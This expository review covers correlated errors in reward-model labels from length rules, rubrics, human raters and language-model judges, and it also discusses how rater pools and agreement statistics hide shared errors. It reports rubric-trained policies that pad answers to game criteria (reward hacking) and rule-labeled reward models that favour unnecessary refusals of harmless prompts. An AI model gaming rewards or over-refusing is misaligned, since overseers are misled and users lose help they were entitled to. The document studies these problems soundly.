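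With β = 0.7, an answer four times as long has a ratio about a third lower. The law holds for large collections of text, so short answers follow it only roughly, but a rule that picks the answer with the lower ratio is still partly a second length rule. Averaging the ratio over a sliding window of fixed size weakens the link, as *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (2019) explains.

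The standard Flesch reading-ease score is 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). Words per sentence and syllables per word are both averages, so adding more text of the same kind doesn't change the score. The score can correlate with length only if style varies with length, for instance if long answers also use more technical words.

A shared dependence on length limits how much a panel of rules can gain from voting. Suppose the longer response is better in 67% of pairs, and five rules each pick the longer response 80% of the time, regardless of which response is better, but are otherwise independent. Each rule is then right 60.2% of the time, and their majority is right 65.0% of the time. The majority beats every member, but adding more rules of this kind can only raise its accuracy to 67%, which always picking the longer response achieves alone. The rules' errors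 have a correlation of 0.33, so even a very large panel has only about three effective votes.

A label model that assumes independent errors would again estimate how often each rule agrees with length instead of how often it is right. Its estimates would be 80% for each of the five rules, and 100% for the length rule if that is included.

The claim that length did this in Hauptvogel and colleagues' data is an inference from how the rules work. It fits the two comparisons in the table, where combining the rules did no better than using length alone. The label model scored slightly lower, so the other rules must sometimes have outvoted length and usually been wrong when they did. Badly estimated weights could have caused that even without much correlation.

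Hauptvogel and colleagues describe the label model as accounting for correlations between rules, but according to its documentation, Snorkel's LabelModel class currently assumes that the rules are independent given the true label. The class accepts true labels only to estimate how common each label is, which doesn't help with preference pairs in random order. The researchers had original labels for the training split, so they could have measured on that split how often two rules err together. They could also have fitted a logistic regression to the votes, which could put all its weight on length if no other rule helped.

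### When more labels make the reward model worse

Adding rule-made labels helped at first. With 5% of UB's original labels, the baseline reward model had an F1 score of 61.34. Adding 1,890 rule-made labels raised it to 63.42, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.28, below the baseline. MT-Bench was an exception, because adding more labels did not turn the gain into a loss there. This might be because the dataset is small or because its length rule was the more accurate of the two in the table. Across the study, the rules helped most when there were few original labels. Hauptvogel and colleagues also had a language model write new responses for the rules to label, and they consider this a promising way to extend a dataset.

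Five percent of UB is roughly 3,000 pairs, so the rules supplied almost 40% of the training labels in the smaller mixture and almost 90% in the larger one. A reward model trained on the larger mixture mostly learns to reproduce the rules, so the drop on UB doesn't necessarily show that it learned a bias the rules share.

However, random errors could also cause a drop, by diluting the better labels. If n original labels join m rule-made labels with accuracy a, and training weights them all equally, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly proportional to

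(n + (2a − 1)m) / √(n + m).

With n = 3,000 original labels and m = 21,242 added labels, the mixture is worse than the original labels alone if the added labels' accuracy, a, is below about 63%. The label model's accuracy on UBP, the sister dataset, was 64.45%, which is too close to that threshold to rule out dilution. By the same formula, the 1,890 labels could help only if more than about 72% of them were right, which is plausible if they were the ones with the highest estimated probabilities. Testing the reward models separately on pairs where the shorter response is better would distinguish dilution from a learned length bias, because dilution would lower accuracy on all pairs, while a length bias would lower it mainly on those.

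### Word lists as safety labels

The three word lists are the rules most closely related to safety. As one would expect, the response with fewer offensive or harmful words was usually preferred on HH-RLHF, but on UB and UBP the response with more of these words was usually preferred.

Length alone could produce this reversal. Suppose one word in 500 is on the list, whether or not the answer is harmful. When a 100-word answer is compared with a 400-word answer, the longer one contains more listed words 48% of the time and the shorter one 9% of the time. A rule that picks the answer with fewer listed words would therefore choose the shorter one in about 85% of the comparisons that don't tie. If the dataset's preferred answers are usually the longer ones, this rule will be wrong most of the time.

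How well a word list identifies bad replies also depends on the topic of the prompts. Part of HH-RLHF consists of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, so a listed word there can be a sign that the attempt succeeded. UltraFeedback mostly contains ordinary requests, and a good answer about the history of a war or the side effects of a drug may need several listed words.

Setting each rule's direction from the data, as one would for length, makes this worse. On UltraFeedback, it would turn a list of offensive words into a rule that rewards using them. Keeping the intended direction doesn't give a useful safety label either, because the rule is then usually wrong and the label model relies on labelers mostly beating chance.

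A language model that reads each response can avoid the crudest of these mistakes. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that differed most in wording. Llama3-70B rates each response on a rule from 0 to 1. For each pair, a smaller model picks the five rules on which the two responses should differ most, favoring rules relevant to the prompt. The response with the higher average on those five is labeled as preferred. Li and colleagues prove that this choice of rules is the most informative, but the proof assumes that the rules' votes are independent given the true preference. Selecting rules with different wording does not guarantee independence, since the same model rates responses on every rule and many rules reward caution.

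They fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,000 pairs labeled this way. Its safety score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.7 to 95.1. Most of the gain came from questions that a model should refuse, where one subset rose from 77.2 to 91.2. On harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, accuracy fell from 96.4 to 93.2. That is only 8 of 250 prompts, but a second experiment points the same way. Li and colleagues relabeled pairs from HH-RLHF with their rules and trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the human ones:

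| Training pairs | Harmless prompts, rule labels | Harmless prompts, human labels | "Do Not Answer" prompts, rule labels | "Do Not Answer" prompts, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 95.8 | 85.7 | 76.1 |
| 2,000 | 90.4 | 95.4 | 86.8 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 90.1 | 72.8 |

Accuracy on harmless prompts fell at a similar rate with both kinds of label, but it was four to five points lower with rule labels at every size. The rules seem to have taught the reward model to favor refusals, including some unnecessary ones. Selecting five rules per pair may contribute to this. When Li and colleagues averaged all 100 rules instead, accuracy on harmless prompts was 95.6, less than a point below the starting model.

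### Rubrics and the effect of optimization

Hauptvogel and colleagues did not train a policy, so their study does not show how a policy would behave if optimized against a reward learned from such rules. Li and colleagues trained two small policies, whose SafetyBench scores rose from 54.2 to 56.8 and from 76.7 to 77.4. But SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so these scores do not measure whether the policies also refuse more harmless requests.

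Rubrics have largely replaced hand-written rules. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the dosage", and a judge decides which of them a response meets. Some developers train reward models to use rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025), for example, trains one model to write a rubric and another to predict the preferred response from it. Rubric quality matters, and *C2* (2026) found that a reasoning reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. Other developers skip the learned reward model and use the weighted share of satisfied criteria as the reward.

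Criteria can overlap just as rules can. With equal weights, a response then gets repeated credit for a single property, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, bound the probability that a rubric picks the wrong response by

exp(−½ (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)),

where w contains the criteria's weights, μ how far each criterion beats chance, and Σ the covariances of their errors. If the criteria are all equally good and every two errors have the same correlation, the fraction is proportional to the effective number of votes.

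Shen and colleagues then set the weights from the correlations between the criteria's scores, which requires no true labels. Five near-copies of a criterion then count together about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much as a single independent criterion, instead of five times. With GPT-4o as the judge, replacing equal weights with these raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% on the benchmark JudgeBench and from 71.2% to 73.7% on a larger set of human preferences. Weights that a language model made up reached 72.4% and 72.6%, so most of the gain didn't require measuring correlations. The content of the rubric mattered far more. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 55.6% without any rubric and 42.9% with criteria written without seeing any sample responses.

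Overlapping criteria also give the policy a more consistent target during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics with a weaker judge and tracked their quality with a stronger one. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5 and then averaged 50.4 late in training, while the weaker judge's score kept rising. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step raised the late average to 57.4. But if three criteria express the same requirement, dropping criteria independently removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains and at all three model sizes. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria by similar wording, which would miss criteria that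 share only a dependence on length.

Such criteria are probably common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified almost 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight is on items that reward a response for containing something. Only 8.6% is on items that depend on the response being correct or leaving something out. According to a grading prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), each extra sentence may satisfy one more item. Padding can therefore raise scores on many criteria at once.

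Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger models, using the rubrics, preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Satisfying more of the criteria that check whether an answer contains something correlated with longer answers and more factual claims, though Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. With a weaker training judge, overall quality in the medical domain fell by 2.26 points instead of 0.95. A better judge therefore reduces the loss, but it cannot correct a preference for longer answers built into the criteria.

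## Human raters who agree on the same mistake

A human rater can read an answer and see that it is wrong, which a rule based on length cannot do. But several raters can miss the same error. Dataset builders usually check raters' work by measuring how often they agree, and this check can't detect mistakes that the raters share.

### What agreement statistics measure

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, can be high by chance. If two raters each flag a random 10% of answers as containing an error, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers.

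Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each of the two raters uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random raters. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the raters' labels differ. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On graded scales, it can give large differences more weight than small ones.

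Correcting for chance agreement can lower agreement scores considerably. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone and whether the tweets offended the workers themselves. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on the first question and 74% on the second, but kappa was 0.48 and 0.30, which implies chance agreement of 54% and 63%. Chance agreement was higher on the second question because workers were less often offended themselves, so two of them were more likely to both answer "no" by chance. In the music benchmark *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), new ratings of musicality matched the original labels 75.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.504.

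None of these statistics uses the true labels. Suppose five of ten answers contain a factual error, and two pools of three raters each look for the errors. Raters in pool A check the facts, while raters in pool B flag answers that sound hesitant. Every rater misapplies their pool's method once, each on a different answer.

| Answers | Tone | Truth | Flags per answer, pool A | Flags per answer, pool B |
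|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Hesitant | Error | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Hesitant | Error | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4, 5 | Confident | Error | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 6, 7 | Hesitant | No error | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8, 9 | Confident | No error | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 10 | Confident | No error | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

In each pool, the raters split two to one on three answers. Two of the three pairs of raters disagree on each of these answers, so observed disagreement is 6 out of 30 pairs, or 20%. Each pool cast 14 flags in 30 votes, so two votes drawn at random from a pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 16 / (30 × 29) = 51.5%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.515 = 0.61 for both pools, but pool A's majority is right on all ten answers and pool B's on only six.

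Swapping answers 4 and 5 with answers 6 and 7 turns one pool's votes into the other's, so any statistic that ignores the answers' content, including kappa, is the same for both pools.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Pool B exaggerates something that Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers assertive or hesitant, and others complex or simple. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, and other groups rated quality and style. The researchers carefully labeled 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results, leaving out answers that refused the request:

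| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Conflicts with the request, crowd | Conflicts with the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd found the fewest factual errors in assertive answers and the most in hesitant ones. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of assertive answers and 12.5% of hesitant ones, but they labeled only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so this difference could be partly chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be chance. The crowd found errors in those answers about a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in hesitant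 answers.

Complex wording had no such effect. The crowd's estimate of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones. Complex wording did seem to hide repetition from the crowd, who found it in only 3.2% of complex answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

Workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But those who marked errors earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. With so little time, it is easy to judge an answer by its tone instead of checking its facts.

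Voting can make such misses more common. In the study's basic setup, four raters marked each answer and the most common mark became the label. If each rater independently notices 30% of the factual errors, and ties count as half, the combined labels record only 22% of them. The agreement statistic did little to reveal the problem. In an earlier experiment with similar answers, the raters' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. Hosking and colleagues describe that level of agreement as good.

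Preference labels usually record overall quality, where factual errors count for even less. In that earlier experiment, a refusal lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, though good answers may also sound more assertive. A reward model can learn to reward an assertive tone because it is visible in the text, just as it can learn raters' preference for responses that agree with them. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models' training is not directly comparable.

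### What raters know about a tweet's author

For safety labels, raters may lack context that changes what a text means. Sap and colleagues studied this with African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. They used an existing model to estimate the probability that a tweet was in AAE from its words. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a dataset of about 25,000 tweets, and of 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another of about 100,000. Each tweet had at least three ratings in the smaller dataset and five in the larger, so combining several ratings had not removed the association.

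The correlation alone doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. The smaller dataset's creators searched for terms from a hate speech database, which could select AAE tweets that contain those terms. Sap and colleagues also assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect, and they acknowledge that testing this would take deep knowledge of social norms.

Classifiers trained on the labels were more biased against AAE than the labels themselves. Among test tweets that raters had not labeled offensive, the classifier for the smaller dataset flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Its overall accuracy on AAE tweets was still 94.3%, which is possible only if at most 12% of them had not been labeled offensive. With so few counterexamples, a classifier can do well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of offense. On a separate collection of tweets,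 the classifiers from both datasets flagged AAE more than twice as often as White-aligned English.

Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also learned its likely dialect, and a third group received instructions to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group rated each tweet. These are the shares of ratings of AAE tweets that were a clear "yes":

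| Information given | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Adding workers who saw only the tweet would have made the 42.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 33.1%. The lower rates aren't necessarily the true ones, though, since Sap and colleagues note that workers may also have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

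### How one group's tilt becomes the label

Most datasets have too few ratings per item to compare groups of raters. DICES, described by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) in *DICES Dataset*, is an exception. Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers had 123 US raters from several ethnic and age groups judge every conversation, then removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The larger part contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States.

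In-house safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34%. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd's majority called them safe, and only 4% safe when the majority called them unsafe. With about 100 raters per conversation, chance rarely decides the majority, so most of this gap must come from views or mistakes that many raters shared. The crowd was more lenient even though a single "yes" to any of 16 safety questions made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

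Agreement also varied between groups, but the ranking depended on the statistic. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters agreed most on the share who chose the most popular answer. One possible reason is that a correction for chance would discount the large majorities in a group that gives the same answer to most conversations.

Such differences affect the label when one group dominates the pool, as White workers did in Sap and colleagues' experiment, where they made up three quarters of the total. Suppose 60% of raters in group X and 30% in group Y would call a reply unsafe, and the pool is one quarter X and three quarters Y. The overall rate is then 37.5%. By majority vote, a panel of five drawn from this pool labels the reply unsafe 28% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than 1% of the time. If the panels were drawn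 only from group X, the figures would be 68% for five raters and 98% for 101. With a larger panel, the label depends less on chance and more on who is in the pool.

Rater pools also differ in everyday preference data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from a public chatbot arena did not favor politer responses, while ratings in two other datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, did. The arena votes also did little to encourage less harmful responses. The datasets contain different prompts, so the raters may not be the only reason for these differences.

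### When disagreement is information

The argument so far has treated a shared bias as an error, but many researchers object that raters who disagree with the majority may not be wrong. They may hold different values, or the item may have more than one reasonable answer. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model can learn. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of harm ratings, found that ratings depend on both the prompt and the rater's traits, and that predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions of a consensus.

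Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters clearly disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Kappa, in a version that counts large disagreements more, was only 0.268 and 0.389. Three of the researchers then sorted samples of the contested pairs by cause. A pair could have several causes:

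| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than annotation errors. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and neither length is a mistake. Sorting the disagreements by cause also requires judgment, and the three researchers agreed on the full set of causes with a kappa of just under 0.6.

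Reward models mostly lose information about whether raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores. It scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on such scores would learn one group's taste almost as firmly as a preference everyone shares.

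Methods that estimate raters' reliability can treat a minority's view as error. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's approach to preference labels, with a tie as a third option. They assume that each comparison has one true preference and give contested pairs less weight in training, though never less than half. Suppose eight of ten raters like short answers and two like long ones, all follow their taste 90% of the time, and every pair differs in length. The method would estimate that the eight are right 90% of the time and the two only 10%. It would then count a vote from one of the two as evidence for the response that rater rejected. Huang and colleagues say that the true preference in their model is a statistical summary and is not meant to force a single correct answer, but in this example the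 method would still treat the two raters' taste as error.

The objection is strongest where the task asks for opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 raters in five countries were told to rely solely on their own preferences. Under that instruction, disagreeing with the majority is not an error. The objection is much weaker for the factual errors that Hosking and colleagues studied, which are errors whatever the rater values. Safety ratings lie in between. Aroyo and colleagues prefer to speak of diversity rather than bias, but they also say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

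### How noisy public preference data is

To separate raters' views from noise, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one rater had scored very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so screening raters by these traits would not remove it.

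This noise does not cancel out. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. A ceiling effect could explain part of the gap in ratings, because raters who score most prompts near 100 have less room to contradict themselves. If lenient raters are less consistent, dropping inconsistent raters also removes sincere views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models. Repeating questions cannot expose a shared error, because a rater who always trusts a confident tone will give the same answer each time.

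Estimates for whole datasets vary enormously. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label if a model's predictions strongly contradict it, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
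| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These shares are not error rates. HH-RLHF has about twice as many samples as training pairs, which suggests that each response was counted separately as good or bad. A decent reply that lost to a better one would then look mislabeled. This could explain part of the high share for HH-RLHF, which records only which response won, while HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have scores or severity levels. Cleanlab would also overlook most of pool B's mistakes, because a model trained on that pool's labels would learn that confident answers pass. Cleanlab might even flag the label of the rare rater who caught an error in a confident answer.

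Pan and colleagues state that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more noise, but they don't measure this. Other studies offer some support. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth of the contested pairs in Zhang and colleagues' samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" choices for testing models. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that PRISM raters who contradicted themselves on generic content, such as greetings, had no real preference to report. They thought raters who did so on value-laden questions had mostly formed a view on the spot, depending on what stood out at the time.

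Without true labels, it is also hard to tell whether cleaning a dataset helps. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) therefore compares cleaning methods by training models on the cleaned data and evaluating the models. If the evaluators also favor confident answers, as the raters did, a method that leaves the resulting labeling errors in place can still score well.

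## Nine language-model judges with the information of two

Kohli tested a panel of nine language-model judges from competing developers and found that their errors overlap so much that the panel provides about as much information as two independent judges. The overlap occurs even though the developers use different training data and methods, which might be expected to make shared mistakes less likely than among human raters from one pool. Other studies also find that language models make similar errors, but they measure this in different ways, and some of the overlap may come from the test items and their labels.

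### Measuring the overlap

Most of Kohli's data come from ChaosNLI, a collection of language inference items, each labeled by 100 people. In its MNLI and SNLI parts, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge reads two observations and picks the hypothesis that better explains what happened between them. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each part and treated the most common human label as correct. The fourth test used 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better response, as it would when labeling data for a reward model.

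Two of the judges came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge got between 28% and 36% of the MNLI items wrong.

To compare two judges, Kohli writes each one's results as an error vector, with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two such vectors:

φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

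where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates. It is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. Two judges who each err on 32% of items would both be wrong on 10.2% by chance. The average φ over the 36 pairs of judges on MNLI was 0.391, and at that value they would both be wrong on 18.7%. When one judge errs, the other then errs too 59% of the time.

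Putting this average into the formula for the effective number of votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The first five judges are already worth 1.96 votes, and no number of judges with this correlation could be worth more than 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
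| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On RewardBench, all nine judges leaned toward the response labeled A, so presentation order may explain some of the overlap. Order can't explain the overlap on MNLI, where reversing the order of the possible labels left the effective number of judges almost unchanged at 2.15. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature also made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94.

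Choosing judges from different developers helped only slightly. The average φ was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

### The simulated panel

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of how the panel would do if its judges erred independently. Kohli sorts the items into three groups by how much the human labels disagree. For each judge and group, he tabulates how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. The simulation uses these rates to draw nine independent votes per item, takes the majority, and repeats this 10,000 times. The simulated judges are as accurate as the real ones, confuse the same labels and have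 the same extra trouble with contested items, but otherwise their errors are unrelated.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for MNLI. Nine independent voters who are each right 67.5% of the time would give the correct label a majority on 87% of items. The correct label can also win without a majority when the wrong votes split between the other two labels, which raises the total to about 94%. The real panel was right on 72.0% of items.

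The judges' actual errors cluster on the same items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items (5.1%), where independence predicts fewer than one. They gave a unanimous label on 319 items, which was right on 290 (90.9%) and wrong on 29. Independent judges of this quality would almost never all give the same wrong label. If a rule accepted unanimous labels without review, about one in eleven of the labels it accepted on this task would be wrong.

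Shared difficulty explains part of the overlap. To estimate how much, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which removes every other link between the judges. The average φ fell to 0.060. A panel with that correlation would have about six effective votes, so human disagreement accounts for only some of the loss. The errors also coincide for some other reason, which could be common training data or items that mislead most language models but not people. This test cannot detect such items.

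### When more judges would still help

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that the accuracy of a very large panel depends on how often the typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If that never happens, the majority gets every item right once the panel is large enough, and correlation only increases the number of judges needed. If it happens on some items, the majority gets those items wrong however many judges vote. An effective number of two does not mean that the panel is as accurate as two independent judges, or that its accuracy has a ceiling.

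Two imaginary panels on a task with two possible answers illustrate the difference. In panel A, each judge is right 95% of the time on half the items and 55% of the time on the rest. In panel B, each judge is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the items and 35% of the time on the rest. In both panels, judges are right 75% of the time overall and their errors have a correlation of 0.21, which limits each panel to 4.7 effective votes. With nine judges, panel A's majority is right 81% of the time and panel B's 83%. As more judges join, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in panel A but falls toward 80% in panel B.

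Kohli's panel probably resembles panel B more closely. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement on the three ChaosNLI datasets with 32 newer judges from ten developers and found effective numbers of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. On MNLI, the majority was right on 68.6% of items, slightly less often than with Kohli's nine judges, and all 32 judges were wrong on 38 items. If the typical judge were better than chance on nearly every item, a panel of 32 should have done much better.

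### Three measures of similar errors

Kohli's result concerns particular panels on a few tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for similar errors among more than 350 models. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average rate was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on HuggingFace, where it would give 13%.

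The 60% and the 59% above measure different things. The 59% is how often a second judge is also wrong when the first one is. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it does not measure how often errors coincide. On preference pairs it would always be 100%, because each pair has only one wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines both aspects in a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, right or wrong, if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies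 as these two, if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for such unrelated models and 1 for complete agreement.

The three measures can differ widely for the same pair of models. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on the answer they choose:

| Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both err | φ | CAPA |
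|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of questions | 60% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 9% of questions, as chance predicts | 60% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 15% of questions | 33%, as chance predicts | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Only φ belongs in the formula for effective votes.

### More accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. By their regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, compared with 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only about two percentage points. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found the same trend among 130 models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

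This makes it risky to build a panel from the most accurate judges. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each of four datasets. Replacing two of the top six with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd raised the accuracy of the majority vote in every case, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so some of this small gain may be luck.

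Agreement on wrong answers can also be much higher than in Kim and colleagues' data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

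In preference labeling, judges can also share errors with the model whose responses they assess. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine judges decide, without seeing the right answer, whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct. They measured the similarity between judge and model separately, on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. With the judged model's accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

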